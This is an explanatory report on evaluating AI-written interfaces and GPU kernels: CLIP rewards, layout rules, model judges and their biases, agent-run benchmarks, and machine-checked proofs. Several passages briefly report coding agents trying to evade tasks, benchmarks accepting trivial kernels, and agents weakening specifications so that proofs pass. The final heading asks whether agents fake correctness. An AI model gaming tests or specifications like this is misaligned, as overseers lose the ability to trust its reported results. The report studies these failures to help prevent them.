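Two screenshots of checkout pages will probably get a high CLIP similarity score because they show the same kind of thing. Common versions of CLIP first shrink the image until its shorter side is 224 pixels. For a screenshot 720 pixels high, that reduces a three-pixel misalignment to less than one pixel and makes small print unreadable. The score is therefore likely to stay high even if a button is misaligned or a price reads $91 instead of $19.

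This matters more when developers train models on such scores. *InterWebCoder* (2026) describes a system for training models to write interactive pages, in which CLIP similarity and passing functional tests each have a weight of 0.5 in the reward. Correcting a fault does not increase the reward if it changes neither the similarity nor the test results.

### What a rule can state

Some visual requirements are as exact as the rules for sorting. Two boxes overlap if each starts to the left of the other's right edge and above the other's bottom edge. Text is too long for its box if its full width exceeds the available width. Cypress's visibility check doesn't detect this, so Cypress shows how to test for it.

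Contrast has a formula too. If L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours, on a scale from 0 to 1, the contrast ratio is

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

Web accessibility guidelines set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 between ordinary text and its background. Grey text with a value of 118 in each colour channel just meets this on a white background. If the text lightens to 170, the ratio falls to about 2.3. Playwright's default screenshot comparison would count no changed pixels, but a test that checks the contrast ratio would fail.

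Even an exact rule needs someone to decide where it applies:

| Property | A rule that a program can check | A case where breaking it may be intended |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Two elements share no area | A badge with the number of unread messages sits on an icon |
| Clipping | All the text fits in its box | A list shortens long titles |
| Contrast | The ratio is at least 4.5 | A button is faint because it is switched off |
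| Target size | A button is at least 24 pixels wide and high | A link is part of a sentence |

Some of the real display faults that Xiao and colleagues classified break exact requirements, while others are matters of judgement. Five doctoral students picked out 111 pages with visible problems, and Xiao and colleagues sorted the problems into six types: covered elements, crowding, overlapping text, poor alignment, poor colour or contrast, and content that spills out of its container. A program can measure the gap between two buttons, but someone has to choose how small a gap is too small. It can also compare the left edges of two headings, but one may be indented on purpose.

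Emphasis is harder to check without knowing the designer's intention. Suppose "Place order" and "Cancel" have the same size and colour. They don't overlap, their labels fit and the contrast is good, but customers can't easily tell which is the main action. Once a designer decides that "Place order" should be the only filled button, a test can check that. But nobody writes down every such decision in advance, and some aims, such as a balanced page or one that matches the rest of the site, may have no agreed measurement. Automated layout rules suit the exact requirements, while vision-language judges are an attempt to assess the rest.

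### Looking right and working right

A page can closely resemble its design and still not work. In *IWR-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models videos of people using real web pages, along with the pages' images, and asked them to write code that reproduced each page. An automated agent then repeated the person's actions on the copy. The benchmark has 113 tasks with 1,001 actions.

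The function score is the share of actions that worked. The visual score compares screenshots taken along the way, with half the score based on the similarity of their text and image features and half on a vision-language judge. The best model, GPT-5, scored 24.39% for function and 64.25% for visual fidelity.

These percentages measure different things, so the 40-point gap has no simple meaning. The visual score also covers only the points in the video that the agent reached. On a task with ten actions, a page that perfectly copied the first screen but did not respond to clicks could score 100% for looks and 10% for function, because opening the page counts as an action. Three doctoral students watched the agent test 100 pages and found only three errors, so the function score seems fairly reliable.

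Newer models have changed the picture considerably. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering-in-the-Loop*, tested GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, and *InterWebCoder* reports results for later models on it and on another benchmark, Vision2Web:

| Benchmark | Model | Visual score | Function score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWR-Bench | GPT-5 | 64.25 | 24.39 | Chen, Liu and colleagues |
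| IWR-Bench | GPT-5.5 | 68.88 | 50.12 | Guo and colleagues |
| IWR-Bench | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.00 | 44.83 | *InterWebCoder* |
| IWR-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.51 | 80.00 | *InterWebCoder* |
| Vision2Web | GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.30 | 76.04 | *InterWebCoder* |
| Vision2Web | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.01 | 36.02 | *InterWebCoder* |

The function score more than tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the visual score barely changed. Part of the rise may come from the setup, because the later experiment converted each video into page states before giving it to the model. But it is no longer true that every model copies a page's looks better than its behaviour. On Vision2Web, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best visual score of all the models tested, but its function score was less than half of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

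In *WebVibe* (2026), a benchmark of 200 websites, five recent models each still scored 3 to 12 points higher for looks than for function.

Models do worse when they have to guess the behaviour from still images. In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six models screenshots of 95 applications without describing how the applications worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest visual score, 73.2, but scored only 8.1 out of 100 for interaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest interaction score, 36.8. In one online shop, the test added an item to the basket twice and then opened the basket page. Claude's version updated the count and kept it on the new page, while Gemini's looked closer to the original but did neither. Some low scores may reflect reasonable guesses that differed from the evaluators', although the scoring allowed for different ways of implementing a feature.

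Experiments that change how a model learns or revises its work give more direct evidence that visual quality and functional correctness are separate. When Guo and colleagues removed their agent's feedback from running its pages in a browser, its visual score fell by 3.7 points and its function score by only 0.5. In *InterWebCoder*, training a small model to imitate the code of working pages raised its visual score on IWR-Bench from 34.1 to 38.6 but lowered its function score from 20.6 to 15.8. Further training that rewarded both visual similarity and passing tests raised these scores to 53.6 and 46.4.

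## What judges an interface better?

A test can check some visual requirements exactly, without an approved image, by reading each element's position from the browser. Requirements that are harder to state need approved images or the judgement of a model or a person.

### Layout rules

Suppose a checkout page has a "Place order" button on the left and a "Cancel" button on the right, and the rule is that controls must not overlap. A program can check it as follows:

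1. Choose a window width and a label. The program might try every width from 320 to 1,280 pixels, with the label in each language and one artificially long label.
2. Load the page in a real browser and wait for the fonts.
3. Ask the browser for the four edges of each visible control.
4. For each pair of controls, calculate

   overlap width = smaller right edge − larger left edge

   overlap height = smaller bottom edge − larger top edge

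5. If both numbers are above half a pixel, which allows for rounding, report the pair unless a designer has listed it as an exception.
6. After a failure, look for the shortest label and the widest window that still fail, to make the fault easier to understand.

Suppose a "Place order" button is 122 pixels wide and starts 16 pixels from the left of the window, while a "Cancel" button is 80 pixels wide and ends 16 pixels from the right. In a 320-pixel window, "Place order" ends at 138 and "Cancel" starts at 224. The overlap width is 138 − 224 = −86 pixels, so the page passes. A German label makes the first button 232 pixels wide, so it ends at 248 and overlaps "Cancel" by 24 pixels. With that label, the buttons overlap in any window narrower than 344 pixels, so a single test at 375 pixels would miss the fault.

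With four labels, the program checks 3,844 layouts without anyone having to approve an image. Trying every width is useful because style sheets often switch layouts at a set width, so a page can be right at 767 pixels and wrong at 768.

A program can check for clipped text and poor contrast. The web accessibility guidelines (WCAG) require a contrast ratio of 4.5:1 for most text but only 3:1 for large text, so the program also needs the text's size and weight. Text on a photograph has no single background colour, so the program has to read the colours from the rendered pixels.

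Layout faults seem to be common in AI-made designs. In *FigmaEval*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 11 models design apps in the design tool Figma, averaging 9.3 screens per task. The researchers reported overlapping elements in 55% of runs, overflowing or clipped content in 54%, and misalignment or uneven spacing in 65%. These figures come from model judges, not from measurements of where elements were placed.

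Coding agents that check their work more may break fewer accessibility rules. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), websites built by coding agents had an average accessibility score of 88.6. Agents that took more actions in the checking phase tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.31 and doesn't show that checking caused the higher scores.

A blank page satisfies every rule in this section so far, just as an empty list satisfies the rule that a sorted list must be in order. So the tester also needs to list the elements that must appear.

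### Relations between renderings

Some rules compare two renderings of the same page, so the tester doesn't need to know where anything should be. If a page switches from a light to a dark theme, its colours should change but its boxes should usually stay where they are. A test can compare the position of every box's edges before and after the switch. It would fail if the dark theme made one label bold and the wider text pushed the next button along.

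Testers can also compare layouts at different zoom levels. At 200% zoom, a window 1,280 pixels wide has room for only 640 layout pixels, so the page should have the same layout as in a 640-pixel window without zoom, apart from small differences due to rounding and scroll bars. To test longer text, testers can make every label's text 40% longer and check that all the controls are still there, in the same order, with nothing clipped.

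These are metamorphic relations, so they miss a fault that appears in both renderings. If a cookie notice covers "Place order" in both themes, the edges still match and the test passes.

### Controlled rendering

Screenshot comparisons can be much stricter when the page always renders the same way. The tester fixes the browser version, fonts, window size and screen resolution, turns off animations, and replaces the clock and network data with recorded values. Rendering an unchanged page 20 times should then give 20 identical images. If it does, the tester can make the test fail when any pixel changes, so that it detects even one altered digit in a price.

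A browser upgrade should be a separate change, so that nobody confuses its effects with those of new page code. Unlike the images, layout rules can cover other browsers, because they don't depend on how each browser draws letters.

Controlled rendering helps less when the only reference is a designer's mock-up, which even a good page won't match pixel for pixel. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (Pan, Shen et al., 2026) describes a website-building system that flags a page if its root-mean-square pixel difference from the mock-up exceeds 0.28. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, almost 8% of the page could change from white to black without exceeding that limit. In a 1280 × 720 screenshot, that area would hold nine "Place order" buttons. The system also checks that required texts and images are present, and asks a model to compare the page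 with the mock-up part by part.

### Vision-language judges

A vision-language judge is a model that scores or compares screenshots. It can rate one page from 1 to 5, choose the better of two pages, or answer checklist questions such as "Is 'Place order' the most prominent button?"

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of judging interfaces on 654 pairs of AI-written websites. For each pair, experts had picked the better site or called a tie. GPT-4.1, the best AI judge, agreed with the experts on 70.3% of pairs when it compared the two sites directly, but on only 60.9% when it scored them separately. Human evaluators agreed with the experts on 84.6%. Always giving the most common answer would have matched the experts on 42%.

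These judges could also read the websites' code, which mattered more than the screenshots. GPT-4.1 scored 69.6% with code alone and 60.6% with screenshots alone. Its 70.3% is therefore weak evidence that it could judge appearance. *PerceptUI* (2026) also reports low agreement on these pairs for judges that saw only screenshots, and suggests that some preferences depended on how the sites worked.

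Checklists help most when a judge scores each design separately. In *FigmaEval*, professional designers chose between pairs of designs without knowing which models had made them. Three recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored the same designs, and the researchers averaged their scores:

| Instructions to the judges | Agreement with designers |
|---|---|
| Give an overall score | 65.6% |
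| Score six broad qualities, such as layout and consistency | 71.2% |
| Score 22 detailed criteria | 76.6% |

Li and colleagues likewise found that yes-or-no checklists worked much better than five-point scales when judges scored each site on its own, but made little difference when judges compared two sites directly.

Huang and colleagues based their list of criteria partly on faults that designers had found in AI-made designs, so the list may miss faults that future models introduce. But a training experiment suggests that the criteria capture something designers care about. The researchers inserted 20 types of error from the list into designs, had Claude Opus 5 repair the designs, and trained a small model on the repairs. Designers preferred the trained model's designs to those it made before this training in 90 of 100 comparisons.

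Some judges favour a page because it is shown first or second. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict after they swapped the two sites in only 83–85% of cases, even though it was instructed to ignore the order. Newer judges may be more consistent, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. In *Screen2Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose which of two screenshots better matched a reference. Swapping the screenshots left its choice unchanged in 360 of 360 cases for one set of pages and 327 of 348 for another.

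Model judges can also take requirements too literally. One task asked for a row of rating stars labelled "Demonstration", and the label on the page was "Presentation". Human evaluators accepted this as equivalent, as their instructions allowed, but the models rejected it. Models can overlook small visual faults too. Even the best one in the DiffSpot experiment missed most single style changes.

### Agents that operate the interface

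An agent that operates the interface can check whether a button works, which a screenshot can't show. It opens the page in a browser, clicks and types as a user would, and reports what happened.

Li and colleagues tested one such agent, UI-TARS-1.5, on 502 small tasks that each asked whether a particular website feature worked. The agent passed only 70% of the working features, and 82% of the features it passed worked. It sometimes failed to carry out the steps and then marked the feature as broken. GPT-4.1, which only read the code, passed 90% of the working features, but only 72% of the features it passed worked. Both were right 75.1% of the time, though the agent rejected more working features and accepted fewer broken ones than GPT-4.1 did.

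An agent also needs a good definition of success. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) first counted a navigation click as successful if the page's address changed. But many sites replace the content without changing the address, and an address can change while the page shows only a fallback screen. This rule agreed with human inspection in 50% of cases, while a rule based on whether the expected content appeared agreed in 88%. The comparison used only 24 interactions, and the researchers chose the new rule after inspecting them, so 88% may be too high.

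*WebVibe* checks the result of an action and ignores changes to the control itself. Accepting any visible change would be too lenient, because a broken search button may still light up when clicked. If a search should reduce a list from eight rows to three, the three matching rows must remain and the other five must disappear.

### Three combined benchmarks

*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 193 tasks built from real websites: 100 static pages, 66 interactive sites and 27 full websites with a server and stored data. An agent runs 1,255 test cases. Each case specifies a goal, the actions to take and the conditions to check, because an instruction such as "test the login function" leaves the agent too much freedom. A vision-language judge separately compares each page with its mock-up, block by block.

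People agreed with the agent's verdict on 218 of 250 checks (87.2%). Agreement on appearance was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The judge's correlation with people averaged 0.66 over 100 mock-ups, compared with 0.78 between people. The median was higher, at 0.80, so the judge must have done much worse on some mock-ups. Vision2Web's leaderboard uses one judge and one agent per season, so scores from different seasons may not be comparable.

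*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,526 tasks in which models build, edit or repair websites. For newly built sites, a model writes a checklist before testing starts. An agent then operates the site in a browser and writes small test programs. The agent may change how a test finds a button, but not what the button must do. A score counts only if a screenshot, log or test result supports it.

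The scoring punishes uneven work by taking the harmonic mean of the checklist items. Suppose a site gets full marks on three items and zero out of ten on a fourth. The zero counts as 0.1 so that it doesn't wipe out the whole score, which is

4 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 10) ≈ 0.31

An ordinary average would be about 0.78.

On 200 samples, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human scores at 0.93 to 0.96, depending on the type of task. This is a different kind of correlation from the one in *Vision2Web*, and part of the gap between the two results may come from broken sites, which any judge can recognise as bad. Each judgement cost $4.66 on average, so judging one model on every task would cost about $7,100. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.02 per judgement, but its correlations were only 0.76 to 0.81.

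People labelled the position and intended behaviour of 8,487 controls in the 18 applications in *VISTA*. The evaluator finds each control in the running application, scores its position and type, and then tries it out. The joint score multiplies each control's position and behaviour scores before averaging. If one button is in the right place but does nothing, and another works but is in the wrong place, the position and behaviour scores each average 0.5, but the joint score is 0.

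The position score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of 40 web applications, although the plausible range was wide (0.36 to 0.86). CLIP image similarity had a correlation of 0.04 on a sample of 20. Guo and colleagues note that agents often used placeholder photographs, which affect the CLIP score but not button positions.

The table shows some of the highest scores, out of 100. *Vision2Web* scores "appearance" by resemblance to the mock-up, *WebCompass* by design quality and *VISTA* mainly by position, so scores can be compared only within a benchmark.

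| Benchmark | System | Appearance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision2Web*, interactive sites | Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.1 | 65.9 |
| *Vision2Web*, interactive sites | GPT-5.1 with Pan and colleagues' system | 57.6 | 80.9 |
| *Vision2Web*, full websites | GPT-5.1 with Pan and colleagues' system | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| *WebCompass*, new sites | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| *VISTA*, web | Grok 4.6 | 73.2 | 66.4 |
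| *VISTA*, web | GPT-6 Astra | 75.6 | 50.5 |
| *VISTA*, Android | GPT-6 Astra | 47.3 | 39.8 |

In *VISTA*, Grok 4.6 had the best joint score on the web, at 55.3, and GPT-6 Astra had the best on Android, at 37.8. An audit found at least one unresponsive control in 90.1% of the web applications. In 44.5% of runs, the agents never opened the design screenshots they had been given.

When building new sites, eight of the ten models Lei and colleagues tested scored lower on implementing the specification than on design quality. These results don't support their description of visual quality as the lowest-scoring dimension for all ten models when building and editing sites.

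Newer models do very well on some related tasks. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8% on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1* (2026), which tests whether models can build web apps from scratch. The score doesn't show how closely the model would follow a visual design, because the benchmark uses different tasks.

### Judges that resemble the author

A judge from the same model family as the author might favour the author's style, or overlook the same faults.

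Some evidence suggests that AI judges favour their own work or that of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that all the image-reading models it tested favoured their own outputs to some degree, and that in nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family, the judge favoured a related model. Results for text judges are more mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to score their own families higher, but Llama 3 8B marked its own work down. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own work and nine marked it down.

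In the interface benchmarks, the effect is hard to separate from real quality. Lei and colleagues considered only Claude models as judges, and Claude Opus 4.5 came first overall by 0.7 points, a lead that a slight bias could explain. In *Vision2Web*, Gemini 3 Pro judged appearance and also came first on static pages. But the same judge put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead on the appearance of interactive sites, 46.5 to 29.7.

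*FigmaEval* offers a better test because the designers who compared the interfaces didn't know which model had made each one. Claude Opus 5.5 received the highest score but was one of the three judges. The designers also ranked it first, so its first place was not just a result of judging itself. It won 78.0% of its comparisons, compared with 68.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

None of these results directly measures shared blind spots. Researchers could do so by collecting faults that one model left in its own pages and counting how many each judge missed. Using another company's model as the judge may not avoid the problem. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites research in which 79–84% of the rules describing models' preferences for web content were common to Gemini, GPT and Claude. A layout rule doesn't have this weakness, because a 24-pixel overlap is the same whoever wrote the page.

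### What people still decide

People still have to decide which rules apply, which exceptions are deliberate and whether a design suits its purpose. They also have to approve changes to baseline screenshots. Reviewing only the differences takes less work, but it hides faults already in the baseline and changes that should have appeared but didn't, such as a new delivery warning missing from the German page.

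Grouping identical differences saves more time. Suppose a new header changes all 120 images of the checkout page. The header looks the same in each of the page's five states, so there are only 24 distinct differences. If a German label also overflows its button in two of the images, a tool that groups each changed area separately shows 26 differences. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes 13 minutes instead of an hour for all 120 images, and the label faults are easier to notice.

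Specific questions make people more reliable too. In a study by Li and colleagues, two experts comparing websites without written criteria agreed on 65% of pairs. With a checklist, experts agreed on 92% of a smaller set. A reviewer who has to answer "Did anything change apart from the header?" will probably catch more mistakes than a reviewer who only has an "approve" button.

A team with too many pages to review can have people check the cases where a judge changes its answer when the order changes. That won't reveal faults the judge misses every time, so people should also check a random sample of the pages it accepts. If they check 100 and find no faults, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the accepted pages have faults that a reviewer would notice.

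## How far can machine-checked proof replace tests?

However many tests a program passes, there are usually inputs that nobody has tried. A proof can cover all of them at once. It usually has the form

∀x : A(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

where f is the program, A is a precondition (what the program may assume about its input) and Q is the specification. A property-based test uses the same kind of rule, but checks it only on the inputs that a tool generates.

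### How a proof covers every input

Suppose a matrix kernel computes each output by adding K products in a loop. To prove that it does so correctly in exact arithmetic, the author states an invariant, which is a fact that stays true throughout the loop: after l steps, the running total is the sum of the first l products. The proof then has three parts:

1. Before the loop, l and the total are both 0, so the invariant holds.
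2. If it holds after l steps, adding the next product makes it hold after l + 1.
3. The loop stops when l = K, so the total is then the sum of all K products.

This works for every K and all values. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq checks each step mechanically, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

Even with a machine-checked proof, people have to trust the specification, the model of the machine and the tools. The specification may not describe what they wanted. The model may differ from the real machine, for example by running threads in turn when the hardware runs them together. The proof checker may have bugs, as may the software that turns the verified program into machine code. Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that such tools have had bugs. They argue that proof is still an improvement, because every verified kernel relies on the same tools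 and many people examine them, whereas each new benchmark has its own tolerances and reference programs.

### Verified kernels for 100 tasks

Martínez and Sorensen's audit found that KernelBench accepts a softmax kernel that returns only zeros. As an alternative, they had agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language for verified GPU programs that is built on the programming language F*. In Kuiper's matrix multiplication, each thread has permission to read both input matrices and write one cell of the output. No two threads may write to the same cell, so the threads cannot race.

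The agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, first wrote a kernel and ran KernelBench's tests, because a failed test wastes much less effort than a failed proof. They then added a specification and a proof, using the verifier's error messages to find the steps it couldn't prove. A text scan checked for commands such as "admit", which makes the verifier accept a step without proof. A person also reviewed each kernel, partly because agents had tried to evade the task early on.

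The result was a verified kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks. Martínez and Sorensen report that 14 of these kernels have exact specifications, which fix the floating-point output completely, although their appendix marks 22 as exact. The exact ones are mostly simple operations such as ReLU and maximum. By the paper's main count, the other 86 are proved correct only in idealised real arithmetic, with no bound on the rounding error.

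For example, the textbook matrix kernel that differed from PyTorch by 53.5 satisfies the same specification as the improved version that differed by 0.03. The proof rules out a wrong index or a missing product, but a tester still has to check accuracy.

Much of the work went into reusable parts, so after an agent verified a kernel for mean squared error, three similar kernels took only about 60 lines each. But people helped design the shared library, and most of the kernels are slower than they could be. Small unverified programs connect the kernels to PyTorch, and a few technical proofs about which parts of the GPU can use which resources are still missing.

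### Proofs about 32-bit arithmetic

A proof can cover rounding too if it models each floating-point operation exactly. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) tried this on 30 KernelBench tasks in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*. Ordinary translation programs, not language models, turned each task's PyTorch reference and new kernel into Lean definitions. An automatic solver then tried to prove that the two definitions gave the same 32-bit results, and an agent could take over if the solver failed. A separate tool, VerCors, checked the kernel for invalid memory accesses and data races.

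Each model had up to five valid attempts per task:

| Model | Same results proved in Lean | Safety proved in VerCors | Both proved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

Floating-point arithmetic has a positive and a negative zero. One of Opus 5's kernels implemented ReLU by returning 0 if y < 0 and y otherwise. Negative zero is not less than zero, so the kernel returned it unchanged, while the reference returned positive zero. A tolerance test can't detect this mismatch because the difference between the two zeros is 0. The sign can matter later, because dividing 1 by each zero gives infinities of opposite sign.

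Opus 5 also tried returning 0 if y ≤ 0. This version agreed with the reference on every input, but Lean's automation couldn't prove that it did, so the system rejected it too. Other rejections came from missing information. VerCors rejected a safe matrix kernel until Opus 5 stated its array sizes, which didn't change the code that ran. A failed proof alone therefore doesn't show that a program is faulty.

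GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax kernel failed all five attempts because it found each row's largest number with a function that ignores NaN, while the reference returns NaN if any input is NaN. The main uncertainty in Shah and Shrestha's error rate was whether a kernel has to copy this behaviour. To prove a kernel correct for all inputs, someone has to decide whether it does. If the precondition had excluded NaN, this difference would not have mattered.

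The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The Lean proof is about a sequential translation, which runs the threads one after another. It applies to the real kernel only if the translation is accurate and the threads don't race. For seven of Opus 5's 30 kernels, VerCors never established this.
- Exponentials are uninterpreted functions, which means the proof assumes only that the same input gives the same output. It can match 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) with the same expression in the reference, but it can't replace it with e^x / (1 + e^x). The reference and the kernel must also use the same exponential function when they run, which may not be true if one runs on a CPU and the other on a graphics processor.
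- The order of addition is part of the specification. PyTorch may use another order, so a kernel that matches the Lean specification exactly may still differ slightly from PyTorch's actual output.

### Verifiers that ignore rounding

Other systems avoid the last problem by comparing programs in exact arithmetic.

**Volta.** Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, present Volta, which runs two kernels on symbols instead of numbers and compares the resulting formulas. For the first of two softmax outputs, a simple kernel might give

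e^a / (e^a + e^b)

while a kernel that subtracts the larger input, m, gives

e^(a−m) / (e^(a−m) + e^(b−m))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^m gives the first, so the kernels are equivalent. The kernel that returns only zeros would fail, because these formulas are never zero.

Volta tries only one thread schedule. Driscoll and colleagues prove that, for the kernels Volta supports, every other schedule gives the same formula if that one has no race or deadlock. But Volta supports only kernels whose array sizes and memory addresses are known in advance and whose data doesn't affect which instructions run. This excludes kernels that sort numbers or pick out the largest few.

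Volta took less than three minutes on every benchmark in the evaluation. But the evaluation compared only the first block of threads in each pair of kernels, so it could miss a fault that affects only the last block.

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) uses a language model to add annotations to existing kernels so that VerCors can check them. It proved memory safety and the absence of data races for 74 of KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks. For another 17, the annotations seemed reasonable but the solver couldn't complete the proof. In one case, removing two terms from a sum made the proof succeed, although the original code was also safe.

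It proved that 14 kernels computed the right function. All were simple kernels in which each thread produces one output. A language model translated the proved definition into the annotation that VerCors checked, and the researchers compared the two by hand. This comparison matters because VerCors could accept a kernel that matches a wrong annotation. In one of the paper's examples, the definition of ReLU is (x + |x|) / 2, but the printed kernel and its annotation both have x + |x| / 2, which gives 3 instead of 2 when x = 2. The missing parentheses may be only a printing error.

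In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) fix the theorem before they see the kernel, so an agent cannot change it to make the proof easier. LARK must first establish that, between barriers, no thread writes to data that another thread accesses. An agent then groups the kernel's instructions into larger segments, and Lean checks that the grouping doesn't change what the kernel does. Finally, agents prove that the segments compute the same function as the PyTorch reference.

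GLM 5.3 verified kernels in PTX, Nvidia's low-level GPU language, for 10 of 12 basic tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 verified kernels for all five of the more complex tasks. The complex kernels took an average of 107 million input tokens each, so replacing a quick test with this kind of proof would take much more computation.

The researchers also tried LARK on ten kernels from widely used software, after adapting them to its restrictions. It verified nine and rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel, because one thread could read an output while another was writing it. The kernel discarded the value it read, so the race did not affect the answer and no output test would have found it. LARK rejects all races, including harmless ones.

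LARK does not model rounding or overflow. It also assumes unlimited memory, so it can't show that a kernel stays within its allotted memory.

The table compares what the five systems prove and what their users still have to trust:

| System | What it can prove | Arithmetic | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuiper | The kernel is safe and computes the specified function | Floating-point for some tasks, idealised for most | The specification, the verifier and the translation to GPU code |
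| Browne and colleagues' system | The kernel is safe and matches a formal version of the reference | 32-bit floating-point | Both translators, the solvers and matching exponential functions |
| LARK | The kernel has no races, finishes and computes the reference function | Exact | The GPU model, the formal reference and the description of the inputs |
| ProofWright | The kernel is safe and, in simple cases, computes the right function | Exact | VerCors and the hand-checked annotations |
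| Volta | Two kernels compute the same function without races or deadlocks | Exact | The reference kernel, Volta itself and the thread blocks it did not compare |

### Proving a concurrent processor correct

Agents have also helped prove much larger concurrent designs correct. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, Lee and Kang (2026) designed a multicore processor and proved that it follows a memory model for RISC-V, an open standard for processors. The theorem covers every program, any number of cores and runs of any length, whereas litmus tests can sample only a few small programs.

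The processor may run instructions out of order, so a core that reads y and then x may get a new value of y and an old value of x. But if it reads the same variable twice, it must not get the new value and then the old one. When the processor detects that a later read of the same variable ran too early, it discards the result and runs the read again.

Lee and Kang split the proof into two parts. They first showed that each core behaves, from the outside, like a simpler core that runs one instruction at a time. They then showed that several of these simpler cores sharing a memory follow the RISC-V model. The split let them handle reordering inside a core separately from interference between cores.

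The researchers designed the processor and the main specifications, and agents wrote most of the proofs in Rocq. The agents could change intermediate steps but needed approval to change the design or its specifications. One agent found that the researchers had left out of a specification a state that a read passes through, so the specification allowed behaviour that the simpler core did not. The researchers also had to correct an agent's rule for indivisible read-and-write operations, which did not account for an earlier write still waiting to reach memory.

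The proof uses a simplified memory without caches, and the design leaves out some features of fast processors. The researchers also tested their translation of the design into a hardware description language. It passed the official RISC-V tests for the instructions it supports and showed the expected reorderings.

Proofs can also confirm bugs. *Mizzle* (2026) describes a system in which language models write machine-checked proofs that concurrent OCaml programs contain bugs. This is useful when an agent reports a possible race, because a valid proof shows that the race can happen under the system's model of OCaml.

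### Specifications that are too weak

A valid proof can be of little use if the specification allows wrong programs. In *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), for example, a coding agent wrote some of the theorems and proofs for a program that learns simple state machines. Lean checked the proofs, but people still had to check that the theorems expressed the intended properties.

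A precondition can also be too strict. If it requires a number to be both positive and negative, no input satisfies it, so the theorem holds for any program. LARK guards against this by proving that some input satisfies its preconditions.

Swamy and Lahiri, in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, look for weak specifications by writing small tests and proving that they must pass. The proof may use the program's specification but not its code. For a sorting function, the method works as follows:

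1. Choose a small input, such as [3, 1, 2], and write down the expected output, [1, 2, 3].
2. Assume only what the specification guarantees about the output.
3. Try to prove that the output must be [1, 2, 3].

One way to check a sorting function's specification is to try to prove that it allows only [1, 2, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 2]. The proof succeeds if the specification requires an ordered rearrangement of the input. If it requires only an ordered list, the proof fails, because [1, 1, 1] would also be allowed. An ordinary test would miss this weakness, because a correct sorting function returns [1, 2, 3] even when its specification is too weak.

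Agents had already implemented and verified 52 algorithms from a standard textbook. Swamy and Lahiri had agents write these tests for the algorithms, and the tests exposed gaps in eight specifications. One was for a hash table, which stores values so that a program can find them quickly. The specification allowed an insertion to fail even when the table wasn't full, so a program that refused every insertion would have satisfied it.

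Another gap involved Prim's algorithm, which connects all the points in a network using links with the lowest total weight. The test used three points, with links of weight 1, 2 and 3. The right answer uses the two lightest links, for a total weight of 3, but the specification mainly fixed the sizes of the output arrays and a few of their values. It did not require the links to connect the points or to have the lowest total weight. Agents strengthened the specification over several rounds until they could prove the expected answer.

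These tests are still examples, so they can miss gaps in a specification that affect only other inputs. An agent could also write a specification that works only for the tests, such as one that describes sorting only for lists of three elements. Swamy and Lahiri had not seen this happen, but they suggest having separate agents write the tests and hiding the tests from the agents that write the specifications.

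### Proofs about layout

Some visual rules are precise enough to prove. On the checkout page with two buttons, "Place order" starts 16 pixels from the left and "Cancel" starts 96 pixels before the right edge. If the first button is b pixels wide and the window is w pixels wide, they don't overlap as long as

16 + b ≤ w − 96

or w ≥ b + 112. A button up to 208 pixels wide is therefore safe in every window at least 320 pixels wide, without anyone having to render the page at each width.

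The proof assumes that the browser places the buttons as described and that b is correct. If a font is missing and the browser uses a wider one, b changes. Proving that nothing covers "Place order" is harder, because the model must include everything that might appear on the page, such as a cookie notice added by another company's code.

Similar proofs can cover clipped text and minimum button sizes. A designer can also guarantee enough contrast for text on a solid background, but not for text placed directly on any photograph a user might upload. A dark theme that changes only colours cannot move any boxes, because browsers don't use colour to calculate layout.

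Proof can't show that a design meets a goal that has no agreed measurement, such as making a page look balanced. Even a proof that "Place order" is always the only filled button doesn't show that customers will notice the button.

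## Do coding agents fake correctness where tests are weak?

When a wrong program passes its tests, the results don't show whether the agent made a mistake or cheated. To find out, researchers have to examine the code, the agent's actions and its report.

### Four kinds of false success

| Kind | Example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
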